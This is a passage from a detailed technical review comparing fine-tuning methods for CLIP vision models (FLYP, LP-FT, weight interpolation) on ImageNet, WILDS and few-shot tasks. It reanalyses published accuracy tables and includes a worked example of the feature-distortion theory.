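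The average ID gain of 1.8 points already weights the three tasks equally, since each has a single ID test set. The two headline numbers therefore use different weightings. Both also combine different metrics, with plain accuracy for ImageNet, macro F1 for iWildCam, and worst-region accuracy for FMoW's OOD results.

The summary also claims a gain of more than one point over LP-FT, both ID and OOD. Without weight interpolation, the ID gain is 1.2 points, but the OOD gain over the seven datasets is only 0.04. The OOD claim holds only with interpolation, which raises the OOD gain to 1.3 points.

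### The iWildCam leaderboard

Goyal and colleagues report that their FLYP entry scored 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD on iWildCam, the highest scores for that dataset on the public WILDS leaderboard at the time. The previous leader, Model Soups, had 57.6 and 43.3. Model Soups averages the weights of more than 70 models, fine-tuned by LP-FT with various settings and augmentations (random alterations of the training images). The FLYP entry combines one fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model, so it takes far less compute to train.

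The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, however. The FLYP entry uses the higher-resolution ViT-L/14@336px, while the leaderboard lists the Model Soups entry simply as a ViT-L. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say they chose the model to get the highest result possible. On iWildCam, architecture can matter as much as FLYP's 2.7-point margin over Model Soups. Two other leaderboard entries, both from ordinary training, differ by 2.9 points OOD, and one uses a ViT-L while the other uses PNASNet, an older convolutional network.

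The only available comparison on the same backbone uses the smaller ViT-B/16, where the best FLYP and LP-FT results, both with interpolation, are 1.4 points apart OOD. The ranking dates from December 2022 and is unchanged in the version published at a computer vision conference in 2023, so it does not establish where FLYP would rank today.

### Few labelled examples

Goyal and colleagues argue that zero-shot models are most likely to be fine-tuned on tasks with only a few labelled images. They tested two binary classification tasks. The PatchCamelyon task is to detect tumour in microscope images of tissue, and the Rendered SST2 task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, shown as an image, as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/16, averaged over 50 random draws of the labelled examples.

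| Method | PatchCamelyon, 4 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | SST2, 4 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| LP | 60.4 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| FT | 63.1 | 71.6 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| LP-FT | 62.7 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| FLYP | 66.9 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 68.0 |

FLYP has the highest average in every column. As the number of examples increases, its lead over the best baseline shrinks from 3.8 to 1.2 points on PatchCamelyon and grows from 0.2 to 4.4 points on SST2. The few-shot gains the paper highlights, 4.6 points over FT and 4.4 over LP-FT, are both from 32-shot SST2. Even with 32 examples, the cross-entropy methods score only 2.4 to 3.1 points above the zero-shot model on SST2.

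For 4 shots on PatchCamelyon, the published uncertainty is 5.0 points for FLYP's average and 5.5 for FT's. These figures are more likely standard deviations across runs than 95% intervals for the mean of 50 runs. If they were 95% intervals, single runs would have a standard deviation of 18 to 20 points, which is hard to believe on a task where guessing scores about 50%. If they are standard deviations, the 3.8-point gain is much larger than the standard error of the mean, but a hospital with one 4-shot training set could not count on it, because a single run might vary by more than the gain.

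The larger ViT-L/14 showed a similar pattern. With 32 examples, FLYP beat LP-FT by 4.2 points on SST2 and 3.1 on PatchCamelyon, but with 4 examples the two methods were within half a point. In few-shot training on ImageNet, Goyal and colleagues report OOD gains over LP-FT of 1.5 points with 4 shots and 0.8 with 16, but only for interpolated models.

### Transfer without a shift

The transfer experiments use full-sized training sets and test on pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Goyal and colleagues used six datasets: ImageNet and iWildCam again, PatchCamelyon, Caltech101 (everyday objects), Stanford Cars (car models by make and year) and Flowers102 (flower species). FLYP had the best mean score on five of the six.

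Most of these gains are small. FLYP leads the best baseline by 2.5 points on iWildCam, 1.2 on PatchCamelyon, 0.8 on ImageNet, 0.4 on Caltech101 and 0.2 on Cars, and it trails LP-FT by 0.2 on Flowers. (The paper's text gives the Caltech101 gain as 1.2 points, but that figure matches the PatchCamelyon column of its table.) The PatchCamelyon lead is also uncertain, because FT, the best baseline there, has an interval of ± 1.3. On EuroSAT, which has ten land-use classes, FLYP reached 99%, about the same as the baselines.

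FLYP did much better than FT on the fine-grained datasets but about the same as LP-FT. FLYP reached 89.6% on Cars and 97.7% on Flowers, compared with 84.4% and 90.4% for FT. LP-FT reached 89.4% and 97.9% using cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss. As on the shifted ImageNet sets, FT is the weak method here, and on Flowers it was 5.5 points worse than linear probing.

### Later figures for FT and FLYP

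Kim and colleagues also report results for FT and FLYP, as baselines for their own method, StarFT. Their ImageNet results cover four of the shifted test sets and leave out ObjectNet. The two papers' averages can be compared by averaging the original paper's per-dataset results over the same four sets.

| Source and model | Zero-shot | FT | FLYP | FLYP minus FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 59.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 5.2 |
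| Kim and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 7.6 |

For ViT-B/16, the gain from FLYP is less than a third of the gain originally reported. FLYP's scores on the four sets agree to within 0.4 points between the two papers, but the FT scores differ by 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2, 3.0 on Sketch, 5.2 on ImageNet-R and 6.7 on ImageNet-A, even though FT reached 81.3% on ImageNet itself in both. On ImageNet-R, FLYP's advantage over FT falls from 5.3 points to 0.1.

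On the larger ViT-L/14, FT falls far below the zero-shot model and FLYP beats FT by 7.6 points. This is a larger gain than in the original comparison, so the results don't simply show that the original study exaggerated it. In all three rows, FLYP is about one point above the zero-shot model, while FT is 0.4 to 6.8 points below it. The size of FLYP's reported advantage therefore depends almost entirely on how far FT falls below the zero-shot model.

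The ID gain on ImageNet is more stable, at 1.3 points in both sets of ViT-B/16 figures and 1.5 points for ViT-L/14. Kim and colleagues also report large gains over FT on Cars and Flowers, of 4.8 and 4.7 points.

The WILDS results are less consistent. Goyal and colleagues give a second set of FT and FLYP scores in an appendix, without intervals, as reference points for another experiment. The table shows FLYP's gain over FT in each set.

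| Source | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, main results | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Goyal and colleagues, appendix | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On iWildCam, Kim and colleagues report 48.5 ID and 36.6 OOD for FLYP, compared with 52.2 and 35.6 in the original main results and 53.0 and 38.1 in the original appendix. FLYP beats FT on iWildCam in every set of results, but its OOD gain ranges from 0.6 to 3.3 points. On FMoW, FLYP's gain of about 2 points in the main results disappears in the later results, where FT and FLYP are level both ID and OOD. This removes much of the evidence that FLYP helps with satellite images.

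The matching FT and FLYP figures in Morelli and colleagues' paper come from Kim and colleagues, so they aren't a replication. Kim and colleagues' figures show that FLYP's gain over FT is unstable. But Kim and colleagues also did not include LP-FT as a baseline, so their figures can't show whether FLYP outperforms LP-FT, which is a closer comparison.

### Why the baselines differ

Kim and colleagues do not explain why their FT baseline is stronger. The starting head is an unlikely cause, because both papers use the zero-shot head. The pretrained model is probably the same too. Kim and colleagues describe their CLIP models as trained on LAION data, but their zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and its variants exactly match those of OpenAI's model, and their FLYP scores are nearly the same.

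Training settings are the most likely explanation. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues list a single learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight decay of 0.1 and ten epochs without early stopping. Goyal and colleagues' search included this combination, but they don't report which settings it selected for FT. The differences of 5.2 points on ImageNet-R and 6.7 points on ImageNet-A are smaller than the 8 points by which the learning rate alone could change accuracy under shift in Wortsman and colleagues' runs. A search guided only by ImageNet accuracy could therefore have picked a less robust FT run as the baseline for FLYP in the original table.

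Copying errors may also play a part. In an appendix table on interpolation, Kim and colleagues give different FT scores for ViT-B/16 without interpolation. The ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 values equal Goyal and colleagues' FT scores, but the ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and Sketch values (70.8, 46.4 and 46.9) equal their *linear probing* scores. The linear probing row is directly above the FT row in the original table, so someone probably copied three numbers from the wrong row. The appendix table's column headings are also out of order. Such a copying error cannot explain the FT row in Kim and colleagues' main table, which doesn't match any row in the original paper, but it does suggest that some of their baseline figures are not new runs.

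Sensitivity to training settings may be enough to explain the disagreement on iWildCam and FMoW. Goyal and colleagues searched 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method, while Kim and colleagues list a single combination for each dataset. If Kim and colleagues used that combination for every method, it may not have been the best one for FLYP on iWildCam, where FLYP's ID score is 3.7 points lower than in the original study and FT's is only 0.9 lower. Their paper also gives two different FT scores for iWildCam ID, 47.2 in one table and 45.2 in another.

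*Improving Baselines in the Wild* similarly reports that minor changes to the training settings improved the baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW, where the FLYP gain vanished. On iWildCam, validation scores were only weakly correlated with test scores, so even a careful search can select a poor run. The paper also reports that choosing settings separately for each evaluation metric is crucial. Goyal and colleagues say they chose theirs by ID validation "accuracy", but they report macro F1 for iWildCam and don't specify whether "accuracy" covers both metrics.

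## Combining contrastive fine-tuning with weight interpolation

Weight interpolation recovers much of the accuracy that fine-tuning loses under distribution shift. It needs no further training and works with any training loss. Comparing FLYP and FT after interpolating both is a stricter test of the contrastive loss, because it excludes any gain that averaging alone could provide.

### Averaging two sets of weights

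Wortsman and colleagues named their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model in the usual way and then average it with the zero-shot model, weight by weight. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot classifier and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the interpolated model has the weights

$$
\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1
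$$

Interpolating with α = 0.5 turns a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards into 0.25. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. After cross-entropy fine-tuning, the interpolation covers the head as well as the image encoder. The interpolated model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Trying another α requires a new evaluation but no training.

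Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data. They tested two CLIP models, fine-tuning either the whole model or only the head. In all four cases, α = 0.5 came within 0.4 points of the best value for the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under distribution shift. On individual test sets, it was up to 2.4 points below the best.

### The curve between the two models

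Each α gives a different model, so one training run yields a curve of ID and OOD accuracies. The table shows part of the curve that Wortsman and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16 after cross-entropy fine-tuning on ImageNet. The last column averages accuracy on four of the shifted test sets. It leaves out ObjectNet because they and Goyal and colleagues seem to score it differently. The same zero-shot model gets 53.0% in one paper and 55.4% in the other.

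| α | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Mean of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 63.4 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 62.1 |
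| 0.8 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 44.6 | 51.0 | 60.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 54.9 |

Lowering α from 1 (the fully fine-tuned model) to 0.7 improves accuracy on ImageNet and on every shifted set. Lowering it further to 0.4 reduces ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points but raises accuracy under shift by 2.8 points. Both fall when α drops below about 0.35.

The best α also differs between test sets. It is about 0.7 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, 0.4 for ImageNet-Sketch, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the two sets on which fine-tuning lowers accuracy the most.

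Interpolation also makes the training settings matter less. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate that gave a much less robust model, but interpolating it produced models as good as or better than any they got by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or other settings. Only a running average of the weights during training, which the later method CaRot also uses, matched the interpolated models. A badly chosen learning rate for the FT baseline should therefore distort a comparison between FLYP and FT less when both are interpolated.

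### Why the average can beat both models

When training changes only the head, averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores, because the scores are linear in the head. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a heron 28 for heron and 24 for crane, and the fine-tuned model scores it 25 and 26. The averages are 26.5 and 25, so the interpolated model predicts heron. For a photograph of a crane, the zero-shot model might score heron 26 and crane 25, while the fine-tuned model scores them 23 and 29. The averages are 24.5 and 27, so the interpolated model predicts crane. It classifies both pictures correctly, although each of the two original models gets one wrong.

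The average works here because the model that is wrong is also less confident. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP, measuring confidence as the gap between a model's two highest scores. The zero-shot model had the larger gap under distribution shift, and the model with a trained head had the larger gap on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often on all the shifted sets except ImageNet-V2, which most resembles ImageNet.

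This explanation does not automatically apply to a fully fine-tuned network, whose scores are not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting weights gives accuracy no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and apparently stays in a region where all the models on the straight line back to them perform well. Wortsman and colleagues found that the interpolated model's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies at every α they tried, on ImageNet and all five shifts. They leave open why the region has this property.

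They do prove a special case. If the scores *f* change linearly with the weights along the line from θ₀ to θ₁, then

$$
f(\theta_\alpha) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta_1-\theta_0) = (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha\, f(\theta_1)
$$

and averaging weights is again the same as averaging scores. The closer fine-tuning comes to this case, the better the heron example describes it.

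Morelli and colleagues found that cross-entropy fine-tuning lowered the encoder's centered kernel alignment (CKA) with the zero-shot encoder to 0.40, and that interpolating the weights of the two models raised it to 0.83. Averaging the two models' image vectors gave only 0.67. If the network were exactly linear along the path between the two sets of weights, an equal mix of weights would produce these averaged vectors. The interpolated encoder's vectors and the averaged vectors had a similarity of 0.93, so linearity is a fair approximation, but the interpolated encoder stays closer to the zero-shot model than the approximation predicts.

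Morelli and colleagues got less favourable results from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the zero-shot model. Interpolation raised the overlap between the features active before and after fine-tuning from 0.19 to 0.43, so more than half of the original features still differ. Penalising changes in the image vectors during training can also keep an encoder close to its starting point, and it kept the CKA at 1.00.

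All of these measurements come from image encoders trained with cross-entropy. Morelli and colleagues did not measure a FLYP encoder, so we can't tell from their figures whether the contrastive loss changes the image vectors less than cross-entropy does.

### Interpolating when the text encoder has changed

FLYP also fine-tunes the text encoder that supplies the class vectors. One could average the weights of both encoders and compute new class vectors from the averaged text encoder, or average only the image encoder and keep the fine-tuned text encoder. With the second option, α = 0 would not recover the zero-shot model, because the original image encoder would be paired with class vectors adapted to the fine-tuned one.

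The interpolation formula in Goyal and colleagues' paper covers only the image encoder's weights, and they do not explain what they did with the text encoder. They describe their curves as running between the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights, which suggests that they interpolated the weights of both encoders. Anyone reproducing the results has to check their code to confirm this.

Wortsman and colleagues had already interpolated the weights of models whose encoders were both fine-tuned. They trained both encoders of two BASIC models contrastively on half of ImageNet's training images, as Pham and colleagues had done, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights. The OOD column is the mean over the five shifted ImageNet sets.

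| Model | α | ImageNet | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-M | 0 (zero-shot) | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| BASIC-M | 0.5 | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-M | 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 73.2 |
| BASIC-L | 0 (zero-shot) | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| BASIC-L | 0.15 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| BASIC-L | 0.5 | 87.9 | 83.4 |
| BASIC-L | 1 (fine-tuned) | 87.5 | 76.3 |

Interpolation at α = 0.5 raised OOD accuracy by 4.1 points for the medium model and 7.1 for the large one. Contrastive fine-tuning had therefore reduced robustness in a way that averaging could reverse, as cross-entropy fine-tuning does. For BASIC-L, which had very high zero-shot accuracy, α = 0.5 was too large to keep all of the original robustness, and a mix with only 15% weight on the fine-tuned model was more accurate under distribution shift.

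### What interpolation adds on ImageNet

For each method, Goyal and colleagues tried ten values of α between 0 and 1 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ID validation data, which they also used to choose their other settings. The table gives the resulting scores for ViT-B/16, with OOD scores averaged over all five shifted sets, and the gain over the same method without interpolation.

| Method | ID | OOD | Gain in ID | Gain in OOD |
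|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 80.0 | 58.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| FT | 82.5 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| L2-SP | 82.2 | 61.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 61.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| FLYP | 82.9 | 63.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's main table gives 58.9 for the OOD accuracy of L2-SP. Its breakdown by test set averages to 61.4 and has 58.9 in the ObjectNet column, so someone probably copied the wrong cell.)

Interpolation adds 6.5 points of OOD accuracy to FT and 3.0 to FLYP, so FLYP's lead over FT shrinks from 5.4 points to 1.9. This closes almost two thirds of the original gap without changing FT's loss. Interpolation also narrows the differences among the cross-entropy methods FT, L2-SP and LP-FT, from up to 5.7 points to half a point.

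Interpolation removes most of FLYP's advantage over the weaker baseline, but it puts FLYP ahead of LP-FT, the stronger one. Without interpolation, LP-FT was 0.3 points ahead of FLYP under distribution shift. With interpolation, FLYP is 1.4 points ahead under shift and 0.8 points ahead in distribution. The evidence for FLYP on ImageNet comes mainly from these interpolated results.

FLYP's remaining lead over FT is 4.9 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on ObjectNet, 1.1 on ImageNet-R, 0.7 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.4 on Sketch, so more than half of the summed lead comes from ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, FLYP reaches 76.0% after interpolation, still below the zero-shot model's 77.7%.

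That shortfall on ImageNet-R is partly due to the rule for choosing α. In the curve that Wortsman and colleagues measured, ImageNet accuracy peaks at an α of about 0.7, where ImageNet-R accuracy is already well below its best. The effect is clearer with linear probing. The interpolated LP scores in Goyal and colleagues' paper match Wortsman and colleagues' scores at α = 0.9 on every test set, so they were probably taken from those results. At α = 0.5, the same model gets 61.0% under shift instead of 58.3%, but loses 1.8 points on ImageNet. Someone who expects shifted data would accept that loss, but validation images from ImageNet alone can't reveal the trade-off.

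The benefit also depends on the quality of the zero-shot model. When Goyal and colleagues used one ImageNet prompt template instead of 80, the interpolated models became slightly worse for every method because the zero-shot model was worse.

### Tasks where the zero-shot model is weak

CLIP's zero-shot scores are poor on FMoW and on iWildCam, where its macro F1 is only about 10, so there is less for interpolation to preserve. In Goyal and colleagues' results, interpolation did not change the iWildCam scores of FT or L2-SP, presumably because the rule gave α = 1. LP-FT gained 1.0 point OOD and FLYP gained 1.5, bringing them to 35.7 and 37.1, compared with 35.0 for FT. FLYP's score has an interval of ± 1.2, so its lead over LP-FT is barely distinguishable from zero. Goyal and colleagues saw no gain from interpolation for any method on FMoW and left those columns out of their table.

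Morelli and colleagues report otherwise for FMoW. With cross-entropy fine-tuning and a tuned α of 0.9, their interpolated ViT-B/16 reached 69.2% ID and 42.1% OOD, compared with 68.6% and 40.2% for the FT baseline in the same table. The OOD score is higher than both published FLYP scores, 41.3% from Goyal and colleagues and 40.1% from Kim and colleagues, neither of which uses interpolation. At the default α = 0.5, ID accuracy fell to 61.5% and OOD accuracy was 40.3%, so the gain depends on keeping α close to 1.

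The 1.9-point OOD gain is hard to attribute to interpolation alone, because the FT row comes from Kim and colleagues and the interpolated model probably started from a different training run. The iWildCam results also suggest that the runs differ. The tuned α of 0.8 gave 44.8 ID and 33.1 OOD, well below the FT row's 47.2 and 35.6. If both rows came from the same run, the tuned result should not be this much worse than FT, because a search that includes α = 1 can always select the fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues also do not state in their main text which data they used to tune α, and tuning on the shifted test data would inflate the result.

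However, interpolation can still be useful when the zero-shot model is weak. Wortsman and colleagues tested the larger ViT-L/14@336px on both datasets with cross-entropy fine-tuning and the default α = 0.5.

| Dataset and test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam ID | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam OOD | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| FMoW ID | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW OOD | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

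A model with a macro F1 of 15.5 is unlikely to have contributed much knowledge of animal species to the 6.2-point gain. Averaging the weights may mostly reduce overfitting to the training cameras. If so, the gain should be large when the fine-tuned model has moved too far from its starting weights, and small when early stopping and a careful search have already limited that movement, as in Goyal and colleagues' runs. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the difference in model size may also matter.

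FLYP's entry on the iWildCam leaderboard used the same ViT-L/14@336px with interpolation and scored 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD. Cross-entropy with interpolation scored 4.1 points lower ID and matched it OOD. The results come from separate studies with different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the contrastive loss improved accuracy at new camera sites.

### Comparing single points from different curves

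Papers usually report one pair of accuracies for an interpolated model, although these depend on α. Morelli and colleagues list WiSE-FT with 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the four shifted sets, and FLYP with 82.6% and 60.6%. This comparison makes cross-entropy look far more robust than contrastive fine-tuning because only the WiSE-FT model is interpolated, at the default α = 0.5. In Goyal and colleagues' results, interpolated FLYP has 82.9% on ImageNet and averages 63.7% on the same four sets.

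Even this fairer comparison is ambiguous. WiSE-FT is 0.7 points better under shift and FLYP is 1.2 points better on ImageNet, but the WiSE-FT point uses the default α and the FLYP point uses the α that maximises ID accuracy. The result changes with WiSE-FT's α. At α = 0.2, WiSE-FT beats FLYP's 63.7% under shift by 0.2 points but trails it by 6.5 points on ImageNet. At α = 0.7, WiSE-FT trails FLYP on both.

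A better method is to hold one accuracy fixed and compare the other. The WiSE-FT curve passes through FLYP's 63.7% under shift between α = 0.55 and α = 0.6, where its ImageNet accuracy is about 82.3%. FLYP has 82.9% on ImageNet, a lead of about 0.6 points. The two can't be compared at FLYP's ImageNet accuracy, because no α brings the WiSE-FT model above 82.6%.

This calculation combines training runs from two research groups, but there is some reason to trust it. Goyal and colleagues' interpolated FT model, with 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 61.9% on the four shifted sets, lies almost exactly on the curve that Wortsman and colleagues measured, near α = 0.7. Goyal and colleagues also plotted complete curves for all their methods on ImageNet, and FLYP had higher OOD accuracy than the others at every level of ID accuracy.

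Choosing α by ID accuracy makes the size of FLYP's OOD lead over interpolated FT uncertain. In Wortsman and colleagues' results, α = 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 all give 82.6% on ImageNet, but mean accuracy over the four shifted sets falls from 62.8% at α = 0.65 to 61.2% at α = 0.75. Validation data can't separate these three models, and the 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as FLYP's 1.8-point lead on the same four sets.

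## Why the starting head matters: theory and the two-stage method

Weight interpolation repairs some of the damage of fine-tuning after training, but a better starting head may prevent some of it during training. Kumar and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument. If the head starts out wrong, gradient descent corrects the error partly by changing the encoder, which alters the image vectors only for inputs that resemble the training data. The head then fits the changed vectors and gives wrong answers for inputs whose vectors did not change. FLYP's class vectors start as the zero-shot head, so the argument also gives a rough idea of when FLYP should preserve CLIP's robustness.

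### The linear model

The theory replaces the image encoder with a matrix *B* that turns an input *x* of *d* numbers into *k* features. The head is a vector *v* with *k* weights, the prediction is the single number *v*ᵀ*Bx*, and the loss is the squared error. The true outputs follow the same formula with an ideal encoder *B*⋆ and an ideal head *v*⋆. Kumar and colleagues make four further assumptions:

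- The pretrained encoder *B*₀ lies within a small distance ε of the ideal one, ignoring rotations.
- The training inputs span only *m* of the *d* input dimensions, with *m* smaller than *d* − *k*. The paper's illustration has *d* = 10,000, *m* = 5,000 and *k* = 100.
- The shifted test inputs vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the head starts at random values or at zero.

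Write *r*ᵢ for the prediction error on training example *i*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder is

$$
\nabla_B = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = v^{\top}Bx_i - y_i
$$

Every term in the gradient contains a training input *x*ᵢ. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, training leaves the features *Bu* unchanged, while features in other directions can change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. If training scaled the features equally in all directions, the head could compensate by rescaling, but it can't compensate for a change in only some directions.

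The matrix *vv*ᵀ − *BB*ᵀ also stays constant during gradient flow, so if the head has to change a lot, the encoder must change too.

### A worked example with three weights

Suppose a model with two inputs and one feature predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂). All three true weights are 1, and pretraining has found *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1 exactly. The input *x*₁ measures something found in photographs, and *x*₂ measures something found only in paintings. The training data are photographs, so *x*₂ = 0 in every example.

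Fine-tuning starts from a poor head, *v* = 0.2. Since *x*₂ is always zero, *b*₂ never changes, and the conserved quantity reduces to *v*² − *b*₁² = 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training stops when the model fits the photographs, which requires *vb*₁ = 1. Substituting *b*₁ = 1/*v* gives

$$
v^2 - \frac{1}{v^2} = -0.96 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx 0.79,\quad b_1 \approx 1.26
$$

The model now fits the training data perfectly. For a painting with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, it predicts *vb*₂ = 0.79, although the true answer is 1. Stopping early would not help, because *v* climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.79 and the prediction for the painting is most accurate at the end of training.

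The table shows how the result depends on the starting head.

| Starting *v* | Final *v*, equal to the prediction for the painting | Final *b*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

Linear probing holds *b*₁ at 1 and trains only the head, which therefore reaches *v* = 1. Fine-tuning from there changes nothing because the training error is already zero, and the model's predictions are correct for both photographs and paintings. Raising the head's learning rate has a similar effect. If it is ten times the encoder's, fine-tuning from *v* = 0.2 ends at *v* = 0.96.

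The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features. Suppose pretraining had left *b*₁ at 0.8. Linear probing would set *v* to 1.25 to fit the photographs and predict 1.25 for the painting. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0.2 would end at *v* = 0.86, which is closer to the correct value. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning would also give 1.25, because the probe would leave no training error for fine-tuning to reduce.

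### What the theorems establish

For the general linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning that holds at every moment of training:

$$
\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right), \qquad \varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2\right|
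$$

Here σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine measures how well the directions missing from the training data cover the encoder's features, and *w*⋆ = *B*⋆ᵀ*v*⋆ is the ideal model written as a single vector. The starting head *v*₀ enters through its alignment error φ, which is zero for a perfect head and large for a random one.

The proof shows that fine-tuning from a bad head gets some group of inputs wrong at every point in training. Features outside the training directions never change, so the model can be accurate there only if the head gets close to *v*⋆. But moving the head that far necessarily changes the features inside the training directions, which causes errors on inputs like the training data.

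The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. For *k* = 100, an ideal model of length one, and a head that starts at zero, the first term in the brackets is at most 0.025. The bound gives no information unless the pretrained encoder's distance from the ideal, which can be as large as 2, is smaller than this term. The proof also drops constant factors.

As the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero, no matter when fine-tuning stops. If the encoder is imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error because it can adjust the features, which linear probing keeps fixed. Both results hold under mild conditions on the angles between the features and the training data.

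The proof for fitting the head first covers only perfect pretrained features. In that case, linear probing finds the ideal head, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning does not change the model. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that linear probing alone is already perfect here. They could not derive an upper bound on the error with imperfect features, so the theory motivates the two-stage method without showing that it beats linear probing.

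### LP-FT and its original results

LP-FT applies the theory's remedy by fitting the head before changing the encoder. For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage of LP-FT half as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning, so that both methods used the same compute. Others had already used the procedure as a rule of thumb, but not to improve robustness.

Their experiments cover six training tasks and ten shifted test sets. The head started from random values in the FT runs and from the linear probe in the LP-FT runs. No run started from the zero-shot head, although they suggest it in their conclusion as an option for CLIP. Only ImageNet and DomainNet used CLIP models. The other tasks used MoCo models, which learn from images without text.

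| Training data and shifted test data | Pretrained model | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small object photos), tested on STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (broad object groups), new subtypes | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (animals), new subtypes | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW (satellite images), new continents | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
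| DomainNet sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet, mean of four variants | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| **Mean over the ten shifted sets** | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| **Mean ID accuracy over the six tasks** | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

(The LP-FT figure for the ImageNet variants is calculated from the overall mean and the other six scores.) On average, LP-FT beats fine-tuning by 9.6 points OOD and 0.6 points ID. Better ID accuracy does not explain the OOD gain, since at CIFAR-10 checkpoints where both methods had 97.2% ID accuracy, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

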